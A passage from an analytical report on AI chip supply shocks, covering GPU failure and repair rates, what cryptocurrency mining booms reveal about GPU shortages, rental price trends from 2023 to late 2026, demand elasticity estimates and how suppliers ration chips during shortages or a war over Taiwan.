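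Repair would also help, and some of it happens automatically. When a row of memory cells fails, an A100 or H100 can substitute a spare row after a reset, but each chip has a limited number of spares. The H100 has no more than the A100, despite having 2.4 times as much memory. On Delta, eight such substitutions failed on H100s and none on A100s, and the operators replaced two H100s because of memory trouble. Once a chip runs out of spares, technicians cannot simply fit new memory, because HBM sits inside the same package as the processor. Loose connections are easier to fix. They can occur when repeated heating and cooling breaks the contact between a GPU and its server, according to Cui and colleagues.

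Stripping parts from broken servers would keep many working GPUs in use. If GPUs failed at random at a rate of 9% a year, 83% would still work after two years, but only about 22% of eight-GPU servers would have all eight working. Technicians could restore most of the other servers by moving working GPUs between them. This is harder in newer designs that fix several processors to one board.

Operators already keep spares for large training runs. The developers of K2, an open language model, kept four spare servers for the 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job on hardware like Delta's would need about 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. During a cut-off, those spares would have to come from the existing stock, leaving somewhat less compute for any one large run than the table suggests.

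Better software can reduce the need for spares. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs would have a fault every 18 minutes, and that restarting the whole job each time would leave only 44% of the time for useful training. They raised that share to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups that can each drop out and rejoin while the others continue. No plausible reduction in attrition would bring nearly as large a gain, though this gain applies only to the very largest runs.

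Chip failures disrupt inference less than training. Li and colleagues describe a system at Huawei that removes a failed chip, which may never return to service, and resumes serving a model in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. An operator could therefore move its less reliable chips to inference and keep the most reliable ones for training, much as Titan's operators considered GPU age when they placed large jobs.

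Some chips keep running but produce wrong results, which makes them harder to deal with. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that such an error occurred every week or two during Gemini training, and adds that heavy training can expose defects that factory tests miss. Meta's engineers needed several hours to several days to trace each case. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes software that ByteDance is developing to predict GPU faults early enough for staff to inspect or remove the device. Such a warning now leads to a replacement, but if supply were cut off, staff would more often have to decide whether a doubtful chip was still good enough for another job.

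### Other parts and newer systems

A working GPU can't be used if the server or network around it fails. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions, while power supplies and solid-state drives caused three each. In Meta's later job, faults in devices on the servers' internal data connections rose to 18% of interruptions, second only to HBM faults at 23%. Many of these device faults came from a firmware bug in the drives, which a software update could presumably fix.

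Power supplies and drives therefore look unlikely to limit the number of working chips as long as operators can still buy them. A war over Taiwan could change that, because Taiwanese firms supply many server parts and TSMC makes chips for network switches. One broken switch can cut off many working GPUs, so operators might benefit from stockpiling switches, cables and power supplies, which cost far less than the GPUs that depend on them.

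The newest systems hold much of the world's compute, and their failure rates are the hardest to predict. Nvidia's recent racks, which cool 72 GPUs with a shared liquid system, have not been in service long enough to show how they age. Liquid cooling could extend chip life by keeping temperatures low and steady, as it may have done on Delta. But Delta's chips were lightly used and produced less heat, and a leak or a failed pump in a dense rack could stop dozens of GPUs at once. Nvidia's B300 also carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, three times as much as Delta's H100s, so it would have three times as many uncorrectable memory errors if the rate per gigabyte stayed the same. That rate was already about a third higher on Delta's H100s than on its A100s.

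## What the cryptocurrency mining booms show about GPU shortages

Demand for GPUs far outran supply twice before the AI chip shortages that began in 2023, first from 2017 to early 2018 and again from late 2020 to mid-2022. Both times, the extra buyers were cryptocurrency miners. Factories kept working, so neither boom involved a cut in supply, but the two booms are still the best record of how buyers, resellers and Nvidia behave when GPUs are scarce.

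Miners run the computers that maintain a cryptocurrency's ledger. Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid miners in its own coin, ether, for being the first to solve puzzles by trial and error. The puzzles required fast memory more than fast arithmetic, so ordinary gaming GPUs worked well. Bitcoin miners had switched to specialised machines years earlier, so most of miners' demand for GPUs came from Ethereum.

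### What a card was worth to a miner

Ethereum paid out a roughly steady number of coins each day, and miners shared them in proportion to their computing speed. A card's daily profit was therefore:

(card's speed ÷ whole network's speed) × coins paid out per day × price of ether − cost of electricity

When ether's price rose, mining became more profitable and more people joined. As the network's total computing power grew, each card's share of the rewards shrank. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) argues that miners keep joining until their expected revenue only just covers the cost of hardware and power. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, applies the same zero-profit condition to the price of the card. If factories cannot make enough cards, miners bid against each other until a card costs about as much as they expect to earn with it.

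According to Wilson's figures, Nvidia's RTX 3080 had a list price of $699 but sold for an average of $1,661 on the resale site StockX in the summer of 2021, and on 2 September it could earn $11.75 a day from mining. *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, an IMF working paper by Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), puts electricity at about $0.07 per kilowatt-hour in cheap countries and $0.21 in expensive ones. If the card drew 250 watts, or 6 kilowatt-hours a day, it would cost $0.84 a day to run at the midpoint of those prices, leaving a daily profit of $10.91.

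| Assumption | Days to recover the price of the card |
|---|---|
| Street price, steady earnings | 152 |
| List price, steady earnings | 64 |
| Street price, electricity at $0.07 | 147 |
| Street price, electricity at $0.21 | 158 |
| Street price, ether falls by half | 330 |
| Street price, network grows 0.45% a day | 292 |

Tripling the price of electricity adds only 11 days to the wait, while a fall in ether's price or a fast-growing network can double it. The growth rate in the last row comes from Bitcoin's history and is the fastest considered in *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations* (Berengueres, 2018). At Berengueres's own estimate of Ethereum's growth, an eight-card rig in Amsterdam never earned back the ether its owner could have bought instead.

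Berengueres also found that late delivery hurt miners more than expensive power. A 140-day delay more than halved the maximum earnings of one Bitcoin Cash mining machine, because a machine earns most in its first months. Miners paid resellers so much for the same reason. The street price of an RTX 3080 was $962 above list price, which the card could earn in 88 days. A miner who expected to wait longer than that for a card at list price was better off buying from a reseller immediately.

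### The first boom

Ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. *Jon Peddie Research Adds Cryptomining to its Data* estimates that miners bought more than three million graphics cards in 2017 for $776 million, or about $260 each. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, gained most from these sales. Fortune (2017) reported that a card could earn about $100 a month where electricity was cheap, enough to cover a $260 card in under three months. Gamers paid more for the mid-range and high-end cards that miners wanted, and by early 2018 some scientists could not buy cards.

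Ether peaked at about $1,400 in January 2018 and was below $100 by December. Nvidia's revenue from products made specifically for mining fell from $289 million in one quarter to $18 million in the next. Its gaming business declined later, because retailers and card makers still had stock to clear. TechPowerUp reported that unsold cards were piling up at Gigabyte, a manufacturer that had bet heavily on mining. In the quarter that ended in January 2019, Nvidia's gaming revenue was 45% lower than a year earlier.

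### The second boom

The second boom was larger and lasted longer, but mining was only one of its causes. Ether went from about $240 in mid-2020 to $4,000 in May 2021. Meanwhile, people stuck at home were buying gaming computers, and chips of many kinds were scarce. In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie notes that the prices of some of the other parts on a graphics card had risen by as much as 70% since the start of 2021.

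Prices rose higher than they had in the first boom. An RTX 3080 sold for up to $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*. TechCentral reported that the retailer Newegg held lotteries several times a week for the chance to buy a card at 60% above list price. The German site 3DCenter tracked shop prices through the year. The figures below, as a percentage of list price, come from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany* and from TechSpot.

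| Date | Nvidia RTX 30 series | AMD RX 6000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 | 304% | 214% |
| Early August 2021 | 150% | 153% |
| 31 October 2021 | 188% | 200% |

The drop over the summer followed a fall in ether to below $1,800 in July, and card prices climbed again as ether recovered.

Estimates of how many cards miners bought differ widely. Peddie estimates that they bought 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or about 700,000 high-end and mid-range cards worth $500 million. He compares graphics card sales with PC sales and assumes that miners bought the unusual excess of cards. This method misses gamers who mined on the side, and Peddie says that the general shortage had made it less precise than in 2017.

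The 25% figure can only refer to part of the market. If 700,000 cards were 25% of the total, the total was 2.8 million, but Peddie's firm also counted 49 million desktop GPUs sold in 2021, or about 12 million per quarter. Miners' share of all desktop cards would then have been closer to 6%.

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* gives a much higher number. It divides Bitpro Consulting's estimate of miners' spending by the average price of a card, which implies that miners bought about 14 million cards between late 2020 and early 2022. That is 10% of all discrete GPUs, including those in laptops, or 19% of desktop cards.

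The size of the Ethereum network supports the higher number. Just before mining ended, the network was as fast as 9 million RTX 3080s or 14.5 million of the slower RTX 3060 Ti. Some of the network's cards predated the boom, but the lower number, 700,000 cards a quarter, adds up to only 4.2 million over six quarters, which looks too low. Miners probably bought between a tenth and a fifth of desktop cards, and a larger share of the models that suited mining.

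Most of the money from higher prices went to resellers. Peddie describes bots that searched online shops and bought cards the moment they appeared. The bots' owners then mined with the cards while advertising them on eBay at a higher price. Hoarding usually ties up money in goods that earn nothing, but these resellers earned ether until the cards sold.

### How closely card prices followed ether

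The Economist described second-hand card prices as moving nearly in lockstep with ether. Statistical studies confirm that the two moved in the same direction but find that card prices responded much less. Wilson compared daily price changes for four Nvidia cards over the summer of 2021. A 1% rise in ether was associated with a 0.22% rise in the price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti. Wilson found no clear link for the other two cards, which cost more for the same mining speed. Miners apparently affected the prices of only the cards that gave them the best value. Even for the RTX 3080 and RTX 3060 Ti, changes in ether explained less than a tenth of the daily variation, and the link had weakened by December as the end of ether mining approached.

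Comparing daily price changes may miss slower adjustments. *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market* (Torres-González, 2025) tracked Amazon's price for one AMD card over a year. In the long run, a 1% rise in ether's price was associated with a rise in the card's price of about 0.3% in the United States and Germany and 0.6% in Japan. When the card's price departed from this relationship, 8% to 14% of the gap closed each day, so half of it disappeared in five to nine days. The German and Japanese results are less reliable because card prices there lacked the random drift that the statistical method assumes.

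If miners alone had set card prices and the network had stayed the same size, a 1% rise in the price of ether should have raised card prices by at least 1%. The measured responses are well below that. Demand from gamers presumably also influenced prices, and miners may have expected any jump in ether to be brief or to attract other miners.

Machines that can only mine Bitcoin give a cleaner test of how supply responds to demand, because gamers don't buy them. Komaromi and colleagues calculate that the average price of bitcoin roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, and so did the hardware cost of earning one. Yet the volume of mining hardware that countries imported rose to only about 25% above its 2018 level. Some of the growth may be hidden, because the customs categories include ordinary computers. But the figures suggest that factories could not increase output quickly even when buyers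 would pay far more.

### What Nvidia did about miners

Nvidia had reason to keep miners away from its gaming cards, since gamers were its regular customers and the 2018 crash had shown how suddenly miners could stop buying. In February 2021 Nvidia halved the Ethereum mining speed of its new RTX 3060, and in May it extended the limit to newly made versions of most of its other gaming cards. AMD imposed no limit because it regarded miners as customers too.

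German prices suggest that the limit had some effect. Nvidia cards carried a much larger premium than AMD cards in May but a slightly smaller one by the end of October, as one would expect if miners had switched to AMD. But according to The FPS Review, 3DCenter suggested that miners had pushed up Nvidia prices in May by buying the last unlimited cards, so the limit may have caused part of the spike that it later appeared to reverse. Gamers still paid nearly double the list price in October. Miners also found ways around the limit, and by May 2022 their software could remove it completely.

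Nvidia also sold cards that could only be used for mining. It first tried this in 2017, when its managers wanted to profit from mining while protecting the supply of cards for gamers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) gives the quarterly revenue from the 2021 version as $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. The total of $550 million was about 4% of Nvidia's gaming revenue that year. Nvidia said that the chips in these cards did not meet its standard for gaming products. If so, the cards added to supply without taking any from gamers, but there were too few of them to make much difference to miners or gamers.

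In 2022 Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the SEC, the US securities regulator, over its disclosures during the first boom. The SEC found that in two quarters of 2017 Nvidia had failed to tell investors that mining was a significant reason for the growth of its gaming revenue, which rose by 52% and 25% from a year earlier. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied this. Its sales staff, especially in China, believed that miners were buying many gaming cards, but the company could not track which ones and had to estimate the number. A chip maker that cannot tell lasting demand from a temporary rush may easily order too many chips.

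### The glut of 2022

Graphics card prices fell by about half in the first five months of 2022. Fortune (2022) cites a price index that dropped 40% between December and April, and reports that prices fell another 15% on average in May. Ether had lost about 70% of its value by then, and miners were selling their cards. AMD's cards in Germany were soon only 3% above list price on average (Tom's Hardware, *European Graphics Card Prices Are Slowly Approaching MSRPs*).

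The slump hurt Nvidia despite the company's restrictions, which Peddie had predicted would prevent another crash like that of 2018. Its gaming revenue fell 44% in a single quarter in mid-2022. It also took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for stock and purchase commitments that exceeded the demand it now expected.

Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022, when the network switched to a system that needs very little computing. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) traced where the computing power went. At least 41% of it moved to other coins at first, but the income from a given amount of mining had fallen by 88%, and after five months only about 12% remained. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched their GPUs to AI and scientific computing, and both reported major losses.

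Retired mining cards would be a poor reserve for a frontier lab. Xing tested Nvidia's most powerful mining-only card, which uses a cut-down version of the A100 chip. Xing more than tripled the card's speed on some language model tasks by changing the software to avoid instructions that the card runs slowly. But the card has only 8 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of an H100's, and a very slow connection to other hardware, so it can run small models cheaply but would be almost useless for a large training run.

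### What carries over to AI chips

AI labs would also lose a lot by waiting, so they would probably pay large premiums for immediate supply. People who already had chips would profit most. They might also keep chips they did not need, since they could rent them out while waiting for a better price. Most chips would therefore stay in use even if owners hoarded them, but they would go to whoever paid the most rent.

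Double ordering is likely as well. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers. The only evidence of this from the mining booms is indirect, namely the unsold stock that followed them. In an AI shortage, padded orders could mislead chip makers about how much capacity to build.

A glut like the one in 2022 seems less likely after a long supply cut. After the two-year cut-off, labs would be so far below the old trend that they could probably use every new chip. A surplus would occur only if demand had collapsed in the meantime, perhaps because of a war or a financial crash. Investors could abandon AI quickly, but no software update could remove most of the demand in a day, the way Ethereum's did.

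The booms are a weak guide to how high prices would go after a supply cut. GPU makers increased production during the second boom, and sales of desktop GPUs reached a four-year high in 2021. Prices in Germany still tripled at the peak, with miners buying perhaps a fifth of the cards. A supply cut would be a much larger disturbance because it would remove all new chips, although labs could keep using the chips they had, just as gamers could put off an upgrade.

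Losing chips also affects miners differently from AI developers. Ethereum's total payout did not depend on how many cards were running, so if half had vanished, the rest would have earned twice as much and miners as a group would have lost no income. By contrast, AI developers who lose a tenth of their chips lose roughly a tenth of the computing work they can do.

Nvidia would also have far more control over who got the chips than it did in 2021, when it sold gaming cards through shops to millions of people and could not tell a miner from a gamer. Most AI accelerators go to a small number of companies that Nvidia deals with directly, so it could choose which of them to supply first.

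## How prices would move and who would get the chips

If AI developers could get no new chips, they would compete for the ones already running, and rental prices would rise until enough developers stopped bidding.

### Estimating the price rise

How far rents rise depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If *e* is 1, a 1% price rise cuts the quantity that buyers want by about 1%. If *e* is 0.5, it cuts it by only half as much. Suppose *e* is the same at every price. Buyers then want A × p^(−*e*) units, where p is the price as a multiple of its old level and A is the number of units they would want at the old price. With supply fixed at S units, the price settles where the two quantities match:

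p = (A ÷ S)^(1/*e*)

In the two-year cut-off, S stays at 100. If, at the old price, buyers would have bought all the chips that the old trend would have supplied, A reaches 300 after a year, so the price rises by a factor of 3^(1/*e*).

| Price as a multiple of its old level | *e* = 2 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, after 12 months | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| Cut-off, after 24 months | 3 | 9 | 81 |
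| Cut-off, after 12 months, if chips in the pipeline lift the stock to 150 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten-percent loss, immediately | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

The ten-percent loss barely raises the price unless demand is very inelastic, and new deliveries would soon undo the rise. For the cut-off, the calculated price increase ranges from modest to absurd depending on the elasticity of demand, *e*, so a forecast needs evidence about *e*.

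### What is known about the elasticity

The best estimate of how demand responds to price comes from the market for tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for when customers use a model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares day-to-day changes in price and use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several providers often sell the same model at different prices. It finds elasticities just above 1.

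For the market as a whole, *e* is probably lower than that. When a customer switches to a cheaper provider of the same model, the first provider loses a sale but total use doesn't change. In a general shortage, every provider would raise prices together, so customers would have nowhere cheaper to go. Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

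Chips are also only part of the cost of a token. If they account for half of its price, doubling chip rents raises the token price by half, so a demand elasticity of 1 for tokens implies roughly 0.5 for chips. But users who have time to adjust can switch to smaller models that need less compute. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet had under 30% of the use, so many customers could still switch to cheaper models.

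These estimates cover inference only. A lab with a fixed budget for training and experiments buys half as much compute when the price doubles, which is an elasticity of 1. A lab that can raise more money to stay in the race has a lower elasticity.

As prices rose, some uses would disappear much sooner than others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that roleplay nearly matched programming in volume but ran on cheap models, while people asking about finance or health used fewer tokens and paid more for each. Roleplay would presumably shrink first. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that the uses least sensitive to price, such as medical diagnosis and industrial robots, will make up a growing share of demand, so later supply shocks will move prices more, as happens in electricity markets. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate the effect.

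SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, GPU rental prices could rise a lot before users cut back. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, helps arrange GPU rentals and is an enthusiastic AI user itself, so its view of the typical customer may be too optimistic.

The total amount buyers can spend limits how far prices can rise. In March 2026, an H100 on a one-year rental cost about $2.35 an hour, or $20,600 for the year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would rent for about $330 billion a year. If *e* were 0.5, a two-year cut-off would raise that annual bill to about $27 trillion, a quarter of world GDP, which nobody could pay. If *e* were 1, the bill would reach about $3 trillion, which is conceivable only if AI revenue kept growing very fast. Demand must therefore become more elastic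 as prices rise.

A reasonable guess is that *e* would be between 0.5 and 1 in the first few months, around 1 after a year and somewhat higher after two. Allowing for chips already in the pipeline, rents would then be two to three times their old level a year into the cut-off and perhaps three to six times after two years. This forecast covers only the loss of chips, not the effects of a war or a recession.

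### Rents from 2023 to the autumn of 2026

AI developers have been through two chip shortages since 2023, and rental prices are the best record of both. The figures below, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, show the range of the middle half of prices, apparently for one-year contracts.

| Period | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| January–March 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
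| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint fell by about a fifth between early 2023 and April 2026, while the world's stock of AI compute grew more than twentyfold, so demand at a given price must have grown nearly as fast as supply. The table of price multiples is based on that assumption.

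According to CNAS, advanced packaging was what limited chip supply in 2023. One-year rents hardly moved during that shortage, but buyers faced long waits. The bank UBS estimated that an H100 took 8 to 11 months to arrive in late 2023 and 3 to 4 months by February 2024. TSMC was expanding its packaging lines quickly, and the midpoint of one-year rents fell by 29% during 2024. Supply had caught up without a collapse in demand, and electricity for data centers became the tightest limit for many companies.

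H100 rents rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, came into use. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, and to image and video generation. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s to rent, half the providers it asked were sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

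If *e* was 1, demand outgrew supply by 38% in those five months. Demand would outgrow supply by 58% in the first five months of the two-year cut-off, ignoring the pipeline. The 2026 shortage was therefore not vastly different in size from the start of a real cut-off, although a cut-off would keep getting worse. But this comparison can't test the formula, because nobody measured demand separately from price. If *e* was 0.5, demand outgrowing supply by only 18% would explain the same price rise.

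Chip rents kept rising. The compute trading platform Ornn recorded an H100 rent of $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H200, which has more memory, rented for $4.56 an hour, and the newer B200 for $6.75. Companies that couldn't get new chips were apparently renting old ones.

Rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 28% from May to November for immediate rental, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents rose less on longer contracts probably because renters expected the shortage to ease.

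These price series measure different things, and some react slowly. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contracts, which account for most of the spending. Cloud companies' advertised hourly prices can stay flat for months while the chips sell out. The shortage didn't show up in SemiAnalysis's composite index, which draws heavily on the large cloud companies. That index fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose 38%.

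### Wafers and memory

The 2026 rents resulted from a shortage of the chips themselves. According to CNAS, TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because customers had double-booked orders after the pandemic and left them with idle factories. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were running at only about 70% of capacity earlier in 2025 but have been full since late that year. In November 2025 the company's chief executive said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make.

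Memory prices rose much further than rents. CNAS reports that in 2025 some DRAM prices increased by more than 600%, and prices of flash memory, which stores data long-term, by more than 300%. Contract prices, which big buyers pay, lagged behind. SemiAnalysis expected them to be four to five times higher in early 2026 than a year before for two common types of DRAM. HBM pushed prices up further for buyers of other memory, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

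Memory buyers seem to respond very little to price. Analysts expected smartphone sales to fall 13% and PC sales 11% in 2026, partly because of the shortage. If memory prices rose fivefold and phone makers used as much memory in each phone as before, a 13% fall in phone sales implies a price elasticity of demand of about 0.09. The true figure is higher, since phone makers can put less memory in each phone. But memory is a small part of the price of a phone or a server, so buyers will pay several times more for memory before they go without it.

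A shock that cut off one component would raise that component's price far more than the cost of renting a finished accelerator. Companies would deploy fewer new accelerators, both because parts would be missing and because higher prices would deter some buyers. In early 2026, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects they no longer expected to be profitable. Meta decided to keep some older data centers running longer than planned.

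### Why rents turned in November 2026

Chip rents had risen for most of a year before The Information, a technology news site, reported a "sudden overhang of supply" in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

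SpaceX, which now owns xAI and rents out much of its compute, made the most visible cuts, lowering the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to 35%, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, puts the new small-cluster rent at $10 to $12 an hour, down from about $15, and notes that large customers were already paying about the new rate. By late November, Ornn's B300 rent was 24% below its October peak.

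SemiAnalysis puts the fall down to new supply. For most of 2026, labs and large cloud companies had taken nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, so very few chips were available for shorter periods and those that were commanded distorted prices. Then three sources of capacity appeared together:

- Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
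- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases.
- About 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting needs new tenants because of the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips.

By early December a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, which would have been very hard in the spring.

There are also signs of weaker demand. According to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, some startups had committed to more servers than they could use. This looks like the over-ordering that shortages tend to produce. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on AI had slowed sharply even as their use surged, because a price war and cheap open models had pushed token prices down. Spending slowed most among the heaviest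 users.

Supply is probably the larger cause, because so much capacity came up for rent at once and because the fall was uneven. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were falling mainly for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and still rising for large, tightly connected ones. He has a strong incentive to say this because he rents out GPUs, but he was also looking to rent GB300s to run the Grok models. If *e* is 1, supply only has to grow 11% more than demand for rents to fall 10%.

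Much of the capacity that brought rents down in November will not open until 2027, so renters were responding to chips they expected later. They would presumably respond to bad news just as early. If Taiwan's factories stopped, chip deliveries could continue for two to four months, but within days owners would stop offering long contracts at the old price.

### How suppliers ration chips

When demand was three times its capacity, TSMC chose which customers to serve rather than tripling its prices. It kept capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they paid less. CNAS cites reports that TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because Google had too little packaging capacity. Offering more money would not necessarily have helped,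 because other customers had often reserved the production lines years ahead.

Long contracts do the same in the rental market. AI labs sign for four or five years and rent 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. They would keep those chips at the agreed rent during a cut-off, so the price multiples estimated earlier would at first apply only to companies that needed to rent more or whose contracts were ending. Labs can also keep chips off the market by renewing. SemiAnalysis found that some tenants were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some were extending them to 2028.

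Long contracts can make a small shock raise rents much more for users without them. Suppose 80 of the 100 units are on long contracts and the ten-percent loss destroys 10 of those. If the other contract holders neither cut back nor sublet, the users who lost their chips must compete for the 20 units on short leases, where demand at the old price is now 30 units. Rent on the short leases then rises by 50% instead of 11% if *e* is 1, and more than doubles if *e* is 0.5.

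Providers that rent out chips also choose among customers by asking for money in advance. A deposit of about 25% is typical for contracts of three months or more, and in early 2026 some customers agreed to pay over 20% upfront even on deals longer than four years, which had been unusual. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that some companies paid more than the current hourly rate to secure capacity for later. These terms favour customers with cash, and university researchers are among the first to drop out of the market.

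A cloud company can also give its own projects first claim on new chips. Microsoft's finance chief said in January 2026 that new chips went first to its own Copilot products and research, and that Azure, its cloud business, would have grown faster if it had received them all. Contracts limit this practice, but sometimes only slightly. Either side can end SpaceX's leases with Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh. In a two-year cut-off, SpaceX could take back all those chips within three months and use them to train Grok, though it would lose billions of dollars a month in rent.

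Resale undoes some of this rationing. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters during the 2026 shortage, much as miners' suppliers resold graphics cards. If contracts allow it, a company with a cheap old lease has a strong reason to sublet the chips to a richer one. An H100 would earn about $150,000 over the two-year cut-off if *e* stayed at 1, compared with $41,000 at the March 2026 rent. But a lab would probably not sublet to a close competitor at any ordinary price.

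Governments could override all of these arrangements. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 has allowed the government to issue priority orders, which companies must generally fill before their ordinary ones. The law covers services as well as goods, so in principle an agency could demand time on a cloud company's accelerators. It can't compel factories in Taiwan or South Korea, and governments there might put their own needs first. No government appears to have commandeered AI accelerators so far, though the November rule on remote access had a similar effect by taking 300 megawatts of them from one group of customers and leaving them for others to rent.

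### Why a war could also cut demand

The forecast that rents would be two to three times their old level after a year assumes that customers and investors carry on as before. They might do so after an earthquake that damaged only chip factories, but a war over Taiwan would hurt them badly.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. GDP would fall by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 14.7% in Japan. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15% of its output. An earlier Bloomberg Economics study, from January 2024, estimated that a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world GDP. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting sanctions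 or any military response. These estimates aren't directly comparable because the studies cover different events and count different losses.

A recession of this size would not by itself cancel out the shortage. Suppose the US loss of 6.6% reduced the demand for compute by three times as much, or about 20%. Demand after a year would then be 240 units instead of 300, still far more than the 100 available. The rent would stay at its old level only if demand fell two thirds below its trend.

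Investors could bring that about more easily than customers could. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, and investors pay for most of this work at labs that are not yet profitable. If research demand stopped growing while inference demand still tripled, total demand would double. If inference demand also stopped growing, total demand would stay at 100 units and rents would not rise.

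| Demand at the old price after 12 months | *e* = 2 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, as before the shock | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| Doubles | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls by a third | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Credit for AI was already tightening in 2026, without a war. CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt, which lenders regard as safe because its customers have good credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds were demanding 15% to 16%, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*. On $1 billion of borrowing, the difference is at least $80 million a year. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that lenders still rely on a highly rated customer or a large cloud company's guarantee when they finance a cluster. In a crash, those guarantees would be harder to get. Bloomberg Economics includes a financial shock in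 its model but warns that the real one could be worse because investors have bet so heavily on AI.

During a supply cut, tighter credit would change who held the world's chips but would not reduce their number, because there would be no new ones to buy. A rental company that could not refinance its loans might have to sell its chips, probably to a cloud company with cash. Labs that depended on investors would give up leases, which profitable companies could take over.

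In a war, rents after a year would therefore more likely be one to two times their old level than two to three times. They could move in either direction in the first weeks, as some companies rushed to secure chips and others ran out of money. Even if rents were low, the stock of compute would be just as far below its old trend. If fighting ended and investors returned before the factories were running again, rents could rise very quickly.

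## How lost computing power becomes delay in AI progress

When a shortage stops new chips from arriving, a lab that keeps its existing chips can expand one use of compute only by cutting another. The delay to AI progress depends partly on which uses the lab cuts.

### What a lab can move from one use to another

OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, and about a tenth of its research spending in 2024 went to final training runs. If both shares held at once, a frontier lab with 100 units of compute would use roughly 50 for inference, 45 for experiments and other research, and 5 for the training runs that produce released models.

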